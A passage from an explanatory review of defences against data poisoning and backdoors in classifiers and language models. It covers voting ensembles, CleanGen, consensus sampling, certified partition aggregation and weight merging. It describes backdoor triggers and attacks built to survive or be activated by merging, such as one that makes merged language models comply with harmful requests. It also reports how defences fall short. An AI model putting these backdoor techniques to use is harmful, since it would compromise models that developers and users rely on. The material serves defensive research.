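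Their attacks had no trigger. The attacker relabelled between 2% and 11% of the training examples so that, for instance, a spam filter would let more spam through. On the spam data, a single model trained on the poisoned examples caught 80.4% of spam on average. An ensemble caught 84.5% when the researchers identified the poisoned examples in advance and sent them all to one member. With risk scores instead, the ensemble improved on the single model by only 2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 with a hash function. The improvement with risk scores rose to 4.7 points when the attacker had relabelled at least 6% of the data.

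Even this small gain depended on the dataset. On a second dataset, used to predict whether molecules are musks, a single model found 79.3% of the musks, while an ensemble built with exact knowledge of which examples were poisoned found 72.2%. The dataset was small and the attackers had concentrated on a few clusters of similar molecules, so sending the poisoned examples to one member left the others with little data about those clusters. Bena and colleagues also tuned their risk scores separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. A backdoor might be even harder to contain, since the other members could learn it from the few poisoned examples that the scores miss.

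### When the answer is free text

Voting is simple when models choose from a short list of answers, but language models mostly write free text, and two good answers rarely match word for word. If two models had a 90% chance of choosing the same word at each of 100 positions, their answers would match about once in 38,000 attempts. Another model could judge which answers agree in substance, but a backdoor in that model might decide the result.

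Using probabilities avoids this problem. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. One model can therefore rate a text that another has written, even if it would have used different words.

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this token by token. It pairs the suspect model with a second, usually weaker one, called the reference model. The suspect model proposes four tokens at a time. For each token, CleanGen divides the probability the suspect model gave it by the probability the reference model gave it. If the result is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and everything after it, inserts the reference model's choice, and lets the suspect model continue from there.

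One of the tested backdoors makes a model insert a line that prints "pwned!" into the code it writes. If the backdoored model gave this word a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gave it 0.001 (invented numbers), the ratio would be 900, so CleanGen would replace the word. Across five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters, the ASR was between 20% and 77% without a defence and between 0% and 3% with CleanGen. The models' scores on a test of helpfulness hardly changed, and CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens when there was no trigger. Writing an answer took 1.3 times as long on average, and the user needs enough memory for a second model. CleanGen always gives an answer rather than refusing.

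CleanGen assumes that the two models don't share a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that it still kept the ASR at or below 5% when the reference model had a different attacker's backdoor, but they didn't test one from the same attacker. In that case, both models would give the attacker's words a high probability, and the ratio would stay low. The method also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, which encourages users to choose two models from one family.

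The design leaves two other gaps. If an input contains a trigger for the reference model's own backdoor, the reference model may give low probability to the suspect model's normal words, and CleanGen may replace them with the attacker's. Also, because a probability can't exceed 100%, the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. A backdoor that changes which of two plausible words the suspect model picks, such as "approve" or "reject", might never reach that threshold.

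### Refusing to answer without agreement

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare whole answers and allow the system to abstain. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
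3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three give an answer probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the two lowest average 0.009, which is 90% of the average of all three (0.010), so the algorithm accepts the answer 90% of the time. If a backdoored model gives an answer a probability of 0.4 and the other two each give it a probability of one in a million, the algorithm accepts it less than once in 100,000 times.

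Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", so it covers harms that nobody can recognise by reading the output, such as a well-hidden vulnerability in a long program. To escape the bound, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, which means four of them if the user has five models and sets s to 2. Consensus sampling can therefore withstand more corrupt models than a majority vote, which fails once three of five are corrupt. However, three corrupt models can still make the system useless by giving zero probability to every answer the two safe ones write, so that it always abstains.

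The system can abstain even when most of the models are safe. How often it does so depends on how much the safe models overlap. Kalai and colleagues calculate this overlap by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each possible answer and adding these up over all answers. With three models, of which two are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power of R. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and 1% for 44 rounds, but the extra rounds raise the bound on the risk from ten times the safe models' average risk to 44 times.

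One experiment tested consensus sampling on an image generator. Two of three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures without visibly changing them. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials when R was 1 and in none when R was 4. But both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the experiment doesn't show how often different models would agree.

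Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, in which case the system would almost always abstain. They expect better results where the form of the answer is fixed, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Users could increase the overlap by choosing closely related models, but such models are also more likely to share a backdoor. The method also needs more computation than CleanGen, since each round requires a complete answer that every model must then rate. The bound applies to a single request, so an attacker who can make many requests gets many chances.

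*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that abstains less often. The variant stores rejected answers, and if none has passed after R rounds, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the stored answers that had the best chance of acceptance. Any stored answer has already failed the original test, so the bound Kalai and colleagues proved does not automatically cover it.

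## How much poison can an ensemble provably withstand?

The guarantees of SafeNet and consensus sampling depend on how many data owners or models are corrupt, which a developer who trains on scraped data can't know. Some partitioned ensembles instead offer a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of training examples change. The proof holds against every attack within that limit, including new ones.

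Ensembles can provably withstand only a small amount of poison. The first ensemble method with a provable guarantee against general poisoning could certify its predictions on half of the test images against about 500 examples inserted into a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, it could certify half of its predictions against only nine inserted examples.

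### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed this method, DPA for short. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example itself. Divide it by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with a procedure that always produces the same model from the same data.
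3. Show a new input to all k models and output the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, choose the one that comes first in a fixed order.

For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. If k is 250 and a photograph's pixel values add up to 1,234,567, dividing by 250 leaves a remainder of 67, so the photograph goes into part 67. Because this assignment doesn't depend on the other photographs, inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. If the developer instead cut a list of photographs into 250 equal stretches, one insertion at the top could push examples across every boundary and change all the models.

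The certificate follows from counting. Suppose the leading class has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂. The worst thing one changed model can do is to switch from the leader to the rival, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore survives any number of changes up to

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if the leader does. If there are several rivals, the one that gives the lowest ρ sets the limit.

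Suppose the traffic-sign company trains 250 models, and 150 of them classify a picture as "stop", 60 as "speed limit" and 40 as something else. "Stop" leads by 90 votes, so 45 changes could tie the vote at 105 each. The prediction tolerates 45 changes if "stop" comes first in the tie-breaking order, and 44 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote of the 250 models tolerates at most 125, since ρ cannot exceed k/2.

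Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The new version may hash to a different part, so one part loses an example, another gains one, and two votes can change. A limit of 45 therefore covers 45 inserted photographs but only 22 altered ones.

The company calculates its certificates from data that may already contain poison. The certificates are still valid, because the proof covers changes that remove poison as well as changes that add it. If no more than 45 changes separate the company's data from the clean data, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong for reasons other than the poison.

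The proof also covers pictures with a trigger, provided the trigger does not fool an ensemble trained on data without poison, as Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A sticker that covers most of a sign could confuse clean models too, and a certificate for the resulting wrong answer would be worthless.

### Getting more from the same votes

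DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example reaches a model that currently votes for the leader. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make this harder for the attacker by sending each example to a fixed group of models. They hash the data into k × d small parts and copy each part into d of the k × d training sets. As in DPA, each model sees about 1/k of the data and each example reaches 1/k of the models.

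The gain comes from checking how each group votes. Changing a model's vote can reduce the leader's margin over the rival by two if the model votes for the leader, as before, but by only one if it votes for a third class and by nothing if it already votes for the rival. Suppose d is 16, and in one group ten models vote for the leader, four for the rival and two for other classes. An example that reaches this group can reduce the margin by at most 22 votes, compared with 32 if all 16 models voted for the leader. The certificate adds up the largest possible reductions, one per group, until the total reaches the margin.

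The method requires training d times as many models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, the training time on one graphics processor rose from about 3 hours to 47.3 hours when d was 16.

Rezaei and colleagues' own method adds a second round of voting and needs no extra training. In this round, every model votes for one of the two classes that led the first round. Each model gives every class a score, so a model that first voted for a third class now votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In the example with 250 models, 40 first-round votes went to other classes. If 28 of those 40 models scored "stop" above "speed limit", the second round ends 178 to 72, and the limit rises from about 45 changes to about 53.

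However, two rounds give the attacker more ways to interfere. They can help two other classes overtake the leader in the first round, or replace the runner-up with a third class that would beat the leader in the second. The certificate has to assume the attacker takes whichever route needs the least poison. Clean accuracy may also drop slightly, because the second round relies on models that got the input wrong.

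The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that an ensemble classifies correctly and certifies against a given number of changes. GTSRB contains 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Finite Aggregation used d = 32, except on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, where it used d = 16. The figures come from Wang and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues, and a dash marks a combination missing from their tables.

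| Dataset and number of parts (k) | Method | Clean accuracy | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | DPA | 70.2% | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| | Finite Aggregation | 70.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| | DPA with run-off | – | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | DPA | 55.8% | – | 44.3% | – | 34.0% |
| | Finite Aggregation | 55.9% | – | 46.5% | – | 37.6% |
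| | DPA with run-off | – | – | 46.1% | – | 37.9% |
| GTSRB, 50 | DPA | 88.8% | 82.3% | 74.2% | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| | Finite Aggregation | 88.6% | 83.5% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| | DPA with run-off | – | 82.6% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 51.3% |
| GTSRB, 100 | DPA | 55.6% | 46.2% | 38.2% | 30.2% | 22.8% |
| | Finite Aggregation | 55.4% | 48.4% | 42.0% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| | DPA with run-off | – | 46.1% | – | 33.5% | 26.9% |

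Both refinements add a few percentage points, but the number of parts matters far more. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts do slightly better than 250 against 10 changes but much worse against 20. On the traffic signs, 100 parts do worse throughout, because each model trains on only about 390 photographs, or nine per class.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but this figure should be treated with some caution. The gain comes from training several models on each part and averaging their scores before the vote. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, going from 16 to 32 models per part raised certified accuracy at 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6%, but on the traffic signs it raised it only from 58.0% to 58.4%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy with 32 models per part was nearly as high without the run-off.

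Certified accuracy slightly underestimates how accurate an ensemble stays against an attacker who wants to do general damage, because it assumes the attacker can choose different poison for each test image. Wang and colleagues measured this gap on CIFAR-10, using DPA with 50 parts and a single change to the training data. DPA certified 67.9% of images individually, but no single change could push accuracy on the whole test set below 68.8%.

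### Random samples instead of fixed parts

Jia, Cao and Gong developed a certificate for bagging at about the same time as DPA. In bagging, each member trains on a random sample of the data, and the samples can overlap, so a poisoned example may reach several members or none. The certificate depends on the probability that a model trained on such a sample votes for each class. The developer can't train a model on every possible sample, so they estimate these probabilities from a limited number of models. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

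Wang and colleagues object that this confidence applies to a test set of fixed size, whereas a deployed system keeps receiving inputs, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong keeps growing. They also report that random sampling certified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 poisoned examples and fewer than 25% against 20, with a certificate error rate of 0.1%. DPA certified about 46% and 34%, with a certificate error rate of zero. The comparison is slightly unfair to random sampling because its certificates cover a somewhat broader class of attacks.

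Fixed parts let an attacker aim each poisoned example at a different model, but Levine and Feizi calculated that this makes little difference when poison is rare. If each model uses 50 of 60,000 labels and the attacker changes 200, the poison reaches 15.4% of models with random samples and at most 16.7% with fixed parts.

### What partitioning costs

An ensemble with more members can certify its predictions against more changes, but each member learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, DPA's clean accuracy dropped from 70.2% with 50 parts to 55.7% with 250 and 44.5% with 1,000. With 1,000 parts, each model had only about 50 photographs, and DPA could no longer certify even half of the test images against a single change. Accuracy held up much better on the handwritten digits. With 3,000 parts, the ensemble was right 93.4% of the time, although the average model was right only 49.5% of the time.

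Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a harder task, a version of the ImageNet dataset with about 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with a three-member ensemble and 18.3% with 16 members, although 16 members can certify a prediction against at most eight changes. With 100 guesses per photograph, accuracy fell less, from 97.0% for the single model to 83.2% for the 16-member ensemble.

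Computation was less of a problem. A model that learns from less data can be smaller, so Wang and Feizi divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of members. The computation in most layers grows with the square of their width, so this keeps the total roughly constant. Training the 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. Classifying 50,000 images took about 78 seconds instead of 14, partly because the final layer, which distinguishes 1,000 classes, doesn't shrink as fast as the others.

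A developer can choose the number of members with little compute by training one model on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until its accuracy is barely acceptable. If the model needs 20,000 examples out of a million, the ensemble can have about 50 members. This rule is conservative for easy tasks, as the results on handwritten digits show.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, proposed by Wang, Levine and Feizi in 2022, turns the same ratio into a limit on all defences. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. Under the conjecture, the amount of targeted poison that any defence can tolerate is proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learning method needs to get a given test input right. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training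 images, so if n were 1,000 for one of its photographs, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisoned examples.

An ensemble can come close to this because the developer can cut the data into N/n parts, each just large enough to train a good model, and the vote then withstands poison in nearly half of them. If the conjecture is right, no other defence can do much better. To tolerate more poison, developers would need either more data or a method that learns from fewer examples.

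In an extreme version of this, Levine and Feizi sorted 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s into two clusters without looking at the labels, then gave each member of the ensemble a single labelled image. One label is enough to guess which cluster is which, so n is effectively 1. The ensemble was right on 95.5% of test images and could certify all of these against 5,952 false labels, or 45.8% of the total.

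Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture's limit is hard to calculate because n is usually unknown. They also argue that the conjecture may be too pessimistic about attackers who can only insert examples and want to lower overall accuracy, because it assumes attackers can delete and alter examples too.

### Sharing data between members

Levine and Feizi found a way to keep accuracy high when the attacker can change only labels. Each member learns from all the images but sees only one part of the labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.0%, twice that of ordinary DPA, and the ensemble could certify half of the test images against 392 false labels. With 400 parts on the traffic signs, clean accuracy was 95.8%, and the ensemble could certify half of the test images against 176 false labels.

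These certificates don't cover the backdoor in the street-sign example. The attacker there supplies whole photographs, and if every member learns from all of them, one bad photograph can affect every vote. Accuracy recovers only because the members share data the developer has decided to trust.

### Could this work for language models?

An ensemble can be certified against 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, only if its top answer leads the runner-up by about 500 votes. That requires at least 500 members even if they all agree, and more than 700 if 80% choose one answer and 10% choose another.

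Souly and colleagues' largest training set has 260 billion tokens, which would give each member of a 500-member ensemble 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model they trained. Giving each member the usual training set for that smallest model would require 6 trillion tokens and produce 500 models with 600 million parameters each. An attacker who planted 1,000 documents instead of 250 would raise the required number of members to 2,000.

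DPA, like other kinds of voting, is hard to apply to free text. A developer could let the members vote on each token, but the guarantee for the whole text would then be only as strong as the lowest certificate of any token in it. Several next words are often reasonable, so some votes would be close and their certificates would be near zero. A language model that only sorts messages into "harmful" and "harmless" avoids this problem.

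Certifying an ensemble looks more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Souly and colleagues needed up to 90 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning, and certifying an ensemble against 90 insertions requires at least 180 members. If 100,000 examples were divided among them, each member would have about 550, which may be enough for a simple task. The certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, not the pre-trained model that all 180 members start from.

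### How much poison would a real attack need?

A certificate has to assume that one poisoned example can corrupt a model, but actual attacks usually need more. Suppose a developer trains five language models on separate parts of a large body of text. The certificate can cover at most two inserted documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, however, 100 documents were too few to backdoor a model of any size tested. If the same is true of these five models, an attack with 500 documents spread evenly among them would probably fail. An attacker who could choose which part each document went into would need perhaps 250 documents in each of three parts, or 750 in total.

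The hash determines whether the attacker can choose the parts. If the hash is the sum of pixel values, someone who knows the formula can work out where an image will go and change a few pixels to send it elsewhere. Wang and Feizi suggest multiplying each pixel by a random weight before adding them up, which makes this harder, at least if the weights stay secret. The certificate holds in either case.

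Wang and Feizi also measured how well DPA works against more poison than it can certify against. They put a black square in the centre of some ImageNet photographs and labelled all the altered photographs as one class. With a square of 16 by 16 pixels and 32 poisoned images out of 1.28 million, the ASR was 70.3% for a single model and 22.5% for an ensemble of 16. With 128 poisoned images, the figures were 95.0% and 83.5%, and with 384 the ensemble hardly helped.

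The ensemble did far better against a single-pixel trigger. It reduced the ASR from 67.4% to 0.4% with 1,281 poisoned images, and from 80.9% to 2.1% with 3,843.

How closely the proof matches practice therefore depends heavily on the trigger. The large square defeated the ensemble with 128 images, about eight per member, which is not very far from the proof's assumption of one example per model. The single pixel failed even with 240 images per member.

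If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, partitioning it gives each member a part that is also about 0.1% poisoned. Beyond the certified limit, the ensemble therefore helps only if an attack weakens when the dataset shrinks and the percentage stays the same. Wang and Feizi call this weakening "poisoning overfitting", because the model memorises a handful of poisoned images without learning a trigger that works on new ones. Souly and colleagues' backdoors should weaken in this way, because their success depended on the number of poisoned documents. The slanted data in *Phantom Transfer* probably would not, because its effect depended on the percentage.

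Some tasks resist poisoning without any ensemble. Suya and colleagues ran the strongest known untargeted attacks on linear classifiers, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, but by more than 30 on the Enron emails. They prove for an idealised case that such classifiers are safer when the classes are far apart and tightly clustered, and when the attacker has little freedom in what to insert. These results concern overall error and don't carry over to backdoors, because an input with a trigger can lie far from any ordinary one.

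### What the proofs leave out

DPA's proof requires each model to depend only on its own part of the data. This condition fails if all members start from the same poisoned pre-trained model, if a shared architecture or the training code contains a backdoor, or if an attacker edits the finished models. In all these cases, every vote may change at once while the certificates remain as high as before.

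The condition can also fail in a less obvious way. Developers usually rescale images before training, using the average brightness of the dataset. Levine and Feizi noticed that the code they had adopted calculated this average from the whole training set, even for a model trained on a small part of it, so one inserted image would slightly change the input to every model. They corrected this by calculating a separate average for each part.

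Training on the same data must also give exactly the same result each time, or a vote might change when the data has not. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. A certificate covers only one training set, so a developer who adds new data must recalculate it. Any poison in the new data counts towards the same limit.

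## Does averaging the weights of several models remove a backdoor?

A certified ensemble may need hundreds of members, and each must process every input. Weight averaging instead produces a single model by averaging the parameters of several models with the same architecture, position by position. The result takes no more compute to run than one member, and it writes free text in the usual way, without comparing answers. Averaging is the simplest form of model merging, which developers mostly use to combine the skills of several fine-tuned models without training a new one.

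Averaging never excludes a backdoored model. A majority vote among five models can overrule one that is backdoored, but averaging their weights gives that model a one-fifth share of the result, which may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

### What averaging does to a backdoor

Suppose N models start from the same pre-trained weights, W₀, and fine-tuning changes the weights of the first model by Δ₁, those of the second by Δ₂, and so on. The average of the models is then

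merged weights = W₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Suppose only the first model has a backdoor. Its change is Δ₁ = c + b, where c is the change that clean training would have made and b is the difference the backdoor makes. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) calculate b, which they call a backdoor vector, by fine-tuning one model with the backdoor and another without it on the same task, then subtracting the second model's weights from the first's. Averaging N models reduces b to b/N, so with five models the backdoor change is a fifth of its original size.

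Averaging also shrinks a useful skill that only one member has. Skills that all the members share survive. Suppose the traffic-sign company fine-tunes five copies of a pre-trained classifier on photographs from five cities, and only one city's photographs include the yellow square. In all five copies, a parameter that helps to recognise octagons rises from 0.5 to about 0.8, so its average is also about 0.8. A parameter that responds to yellow squares rises from 0 to 1 in one copy and stays at 0 in the others, so its average is 0.2. (Real networks spread both skills over many parameters.)

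Measurements on image classifiers are consistent with this. Pawlak and colleagues compared the changes that fine-tuning made in different models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.55 for models trained on the same task. Averaging ten equally large changes with this similarity gives a change 77% as large as each of them, while a backdoor in one of the ten shrinks to 10% of its original size. For models trained on different tasks, the similarity was close to 0, so averaging weakens what each model learned for its own task about as much as it weakens a backdoor.

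Dividing b by ten doesn't divide the attack success rate (ASR) by ten, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights. When Pawlak and colleagues added increasing multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean model, the ASR rose sharply while accuracy stayed level. A backdoor may therefore work almost perfectly at a third of its strength but hardly at all at a quarter.

### Merging backdoored text classifiers

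Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, were the first to propose merging models to clean backdoored ones. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from Google, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Five versions had a backdoor that made the model answer "negative" when it was triggered. Each version had a different kind of trigger: rare strings such as "cf", the sentence "I watched this movie", an unusual sentence structure, a pattern of substituted synonyms, or a set of ordinary words that the poisoned data tied to the label. The poison ratio was 20%.

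The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each trigger before and after merging. The last column shows how often a clean model makes the error the attacker wants. Clean models make mistakes and some triggers distort the sentence, so this rate is above zero and is roughly the lowest ASR a defence can reach.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | All five and one clean model merged | Clean model alone |
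|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Word associations | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Clean accuracy was about 93% after every merge, slightly higher than for the backdoored models alone.

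Merging five backdoored models weakened the backdoors more than merging one of them with a clean model, because each backdoor keeps a fifth of its strength in the first case and half in the second. Another attacker's model can therefore be as useful as a clean one for weakening a backdoor, provided that it has a different backdoor.

Arora and colleagues didn't test models that share a trigger. If all five models had the same backdoor vector b, their average would also contain b, and the backdoor would stay at full strength. If only two had it, the average would contain two fifths of b.

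The six-model merge gave mixed results on other tasks. The average ASR fell from 91.0% to 2.8% for sorting news articles by topic, and from 98.9% to 26.5% for judging whether a sentence answers a question. For spotting offensive posts it fell only from 96.8% to 50.5%, but a clean model's ASR was already 42.4%. Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point on each task.

The method worked about as well on larger models. After merging, the rare strings had an ASR of 7% on Llama 2 and 5% on Mistral, which have 7 billion parameters each. The poison ratio made little difference. For the synonym trigger, the ASR after merging was 26.8% when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data and 32.0% at 20%.

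### How many models are enough?

Averaging only two models often fails to remove a backdoor. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored film-review classifier with clean classifiers trained on other collections of reviews. When they merged it with one trained on reviews from the film site IMDb, the rare strings still had an ASR of 99.5%. With one trained on Amazon product reviews, the ASR was 78.0%. Merging the backdoored model with both of these and a third clean model, trained on Yelp reviews, lowered the ASR to 13.1%.

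The length of training also mattered. Merging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean model trained for three gave an attack success rate of 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training probably moves the weights further, so the backdoor's change is still large after averaging halves it.

Merging a backdoored model with one clean model sometimes removes most of the backdoor's effect. Arora and colleagues downloaded language models from a competition on detecting hidden behaviour. When the prompt contained a trigger, these models wrote an attacker's chosen text in 98.5% of their answers. Merging with one clean model reduced this to 2.0%. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so they can't tell whether merging two models was enough in their own case.

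Someone who has only one suspect model can make a partner for it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, fine-tune the original pre-trained model on a small set of clean examples, less than a tenth of the usual training data, and then merge it with the suspect model:

merged weights = t × clean model + (1 − t) × suspect model

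The user can choose a t above one half to give the clean model more weight. The full method also adds text to each prompt to contradict what the backdoor has taught the model. On Llama 2, the two steps together reduced the ASR of five attacks on a film-review task from 74–100% to 2–9%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from merging. The method also needs a clean copy of the pre-trained model, which the user may not have.

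### A backdoor that wakes up after merging

These backdoors were all active before merging, but *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that merging activates. On its own, the compromised language model refuses harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. Once a developer merges it with other models fine-tuned from the same base, the trigger makes the merged model comply.

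The researchers tested whether averaging stops this attack. The first row of figures shows the attack success rate (ASR) when each model's change had a weight of 1/N, as in the formula above. The second row shows the ASR when they added every change at full strength, in a test on versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-9B.

| Number of merged models | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
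| Mean of the changes | 91.67% | 87.5% | 16.67% | 4.17% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes at full strength | 95.83% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 93.33% |

Averaging has two opposite effects on this backdoor. It brings in the other models' changes, which activate the backdoor, and it scales down the attacker's change, which weakens it. With two or three models the first effect is stronger, so a user who merges two models for safety would activate a backdoor that was harmless before. The attack success rate dropped sharply when the compromised model's share of the average fell from a third to a quarter.

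When each model's change was added at full strength, the number of models made almost no difference, because nothing scaled the backdoor down. Merging at full strength is realistic because developers often merge models to combine different skills, and dividing each model's change by seven would weaken those skills too. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that developers commonly add new models to an existing one step by step at full strength. But doing so also removed nearly all of the safety training, since the seven-model merge complied with 92.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

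These ASRs may overstate how often the attack produces harmful answers. The main measure looks for keywords that indicate a refusal, so an answer can count as a success for the attacker without containing anything harmful. In the study's main experiments, which used models from three families, this measure gave ASRs between 86% and 96% after merging. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were harmful, the range was 72% to 86%, which is still a serious failure.

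Checking each model before merging would not have caught the backdoor. BEAT, a detector designed to distinguish requests with a trigger from requests without one, scored between 50% (chance) and 57% on the compromised models before merging, and between 94% and 100% on the merged models. Developers therefore need to test the merged model as well as the models that went into it.

The merging method can also affect how well a backdoor survives. TIES discards small weight changes and, where the models' changes point in opposite directions, keeps only those in one direction. In Arora and colleagues' main film-review test, it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22.8%, compared with 23.1% for plain averaging. But when Chen, Chen and colleagues tried a different backdoor in a merge of three models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 91.67% with TIES and 6.67% with a method that adds up the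 changes.

### When backdoors add up or cancel out

If two of the N models have backdoors, the merged model contains (b₁ + b₂)/N. If b₁ and b₂ point in similar directions, they reinforce each other. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel out. If they are unrelated, each backdoor is scaled by 1/N.

Pawlak and colleagues studied this with image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Their triggers were patches covering 1% of an image. Adding a second backdoor vector to a model often raised the attack success rate of the first. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker when they targeted different classes or came from different tasks.

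One backdoor can strengthen another without being strengthened in return. The vector of a simple patch backdoor strengthened a more sophisticated attack called BadMerging, but BadMerging's vector didn't strengthen the patch backdoor. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't fully predict which backdoors will strengthen others.

This may explain why merging five backdoored models worked so well for Arora and colleagues. Their backdoors had the same target, which could have made them reinforce each other, but used very different kinds of triggers, so the backdoor vectors may have had little in common. Arora and colleagues didn't measure this. Merging could work much less well if five attackers used similar triggers.

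### Attacks that survive averaging

BadMerging, published in 2024, is a backdoor attack designed to survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues compared it with the simple patch by averaging one backdoored classifier with nine clean ones trained on the same task. The simple patch had an ASR of 0.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.3% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. BadMerging had an ASR of 27.3% on CIFAR-100 and 84.0% on the ImageNet version. In a merge of six models trained on different tasks, each with a weight of 0.2, BadMerging's ASR was 99.9% on both datasets.

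A stronger attack designed by Pawlak and colleagues had a success rate of 97.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.99% on ImageNet against a model made by averaging the weights of ten models. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of what ten clean models achieved, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

Pawlak and colleagues attribute BadMerging's resilience to weaknesses that already exist in the pre-trained model. BadMerging's triggers had some effect even when every merged model was clean. Averaging N models divides each model's fine-tuning changes by N but leaves the pre-trained weights, W₀, unchanged, so adding clean models doesn't dilute a weakness in W₀. The triggers stayed effective no matter how many clean models were merged when the models had learned different tasks, but when they had all learned the same task, their shared changes gradually reduced the effect.

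Similarity between backdoors can also help the defender. Pawlak and colleagues trained a model with a white square as the trigger, calculated its backdoor vector, and subtracted 0.3 times this vector during merging. This requires no knowledge of the real attack. BadMerging's ASR fell from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet. Subtracting more lowers the ASR further but reduces accuracy somewhat. The same subtraction had almost no effect on their own stronger attack on ImageNet, where the ASR stayed above 99%. They describe the method as a simple baseline for further research.

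### Choosing models to merge

Averaging, unlike voting, needs models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same starting weights. Two networks trained from different random weights may use different neurons for the same job, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated weights. Arora and colleagues add that the models must have the same kind of output, which rules out merging a sentiment classifier with one that sorts news by topic.

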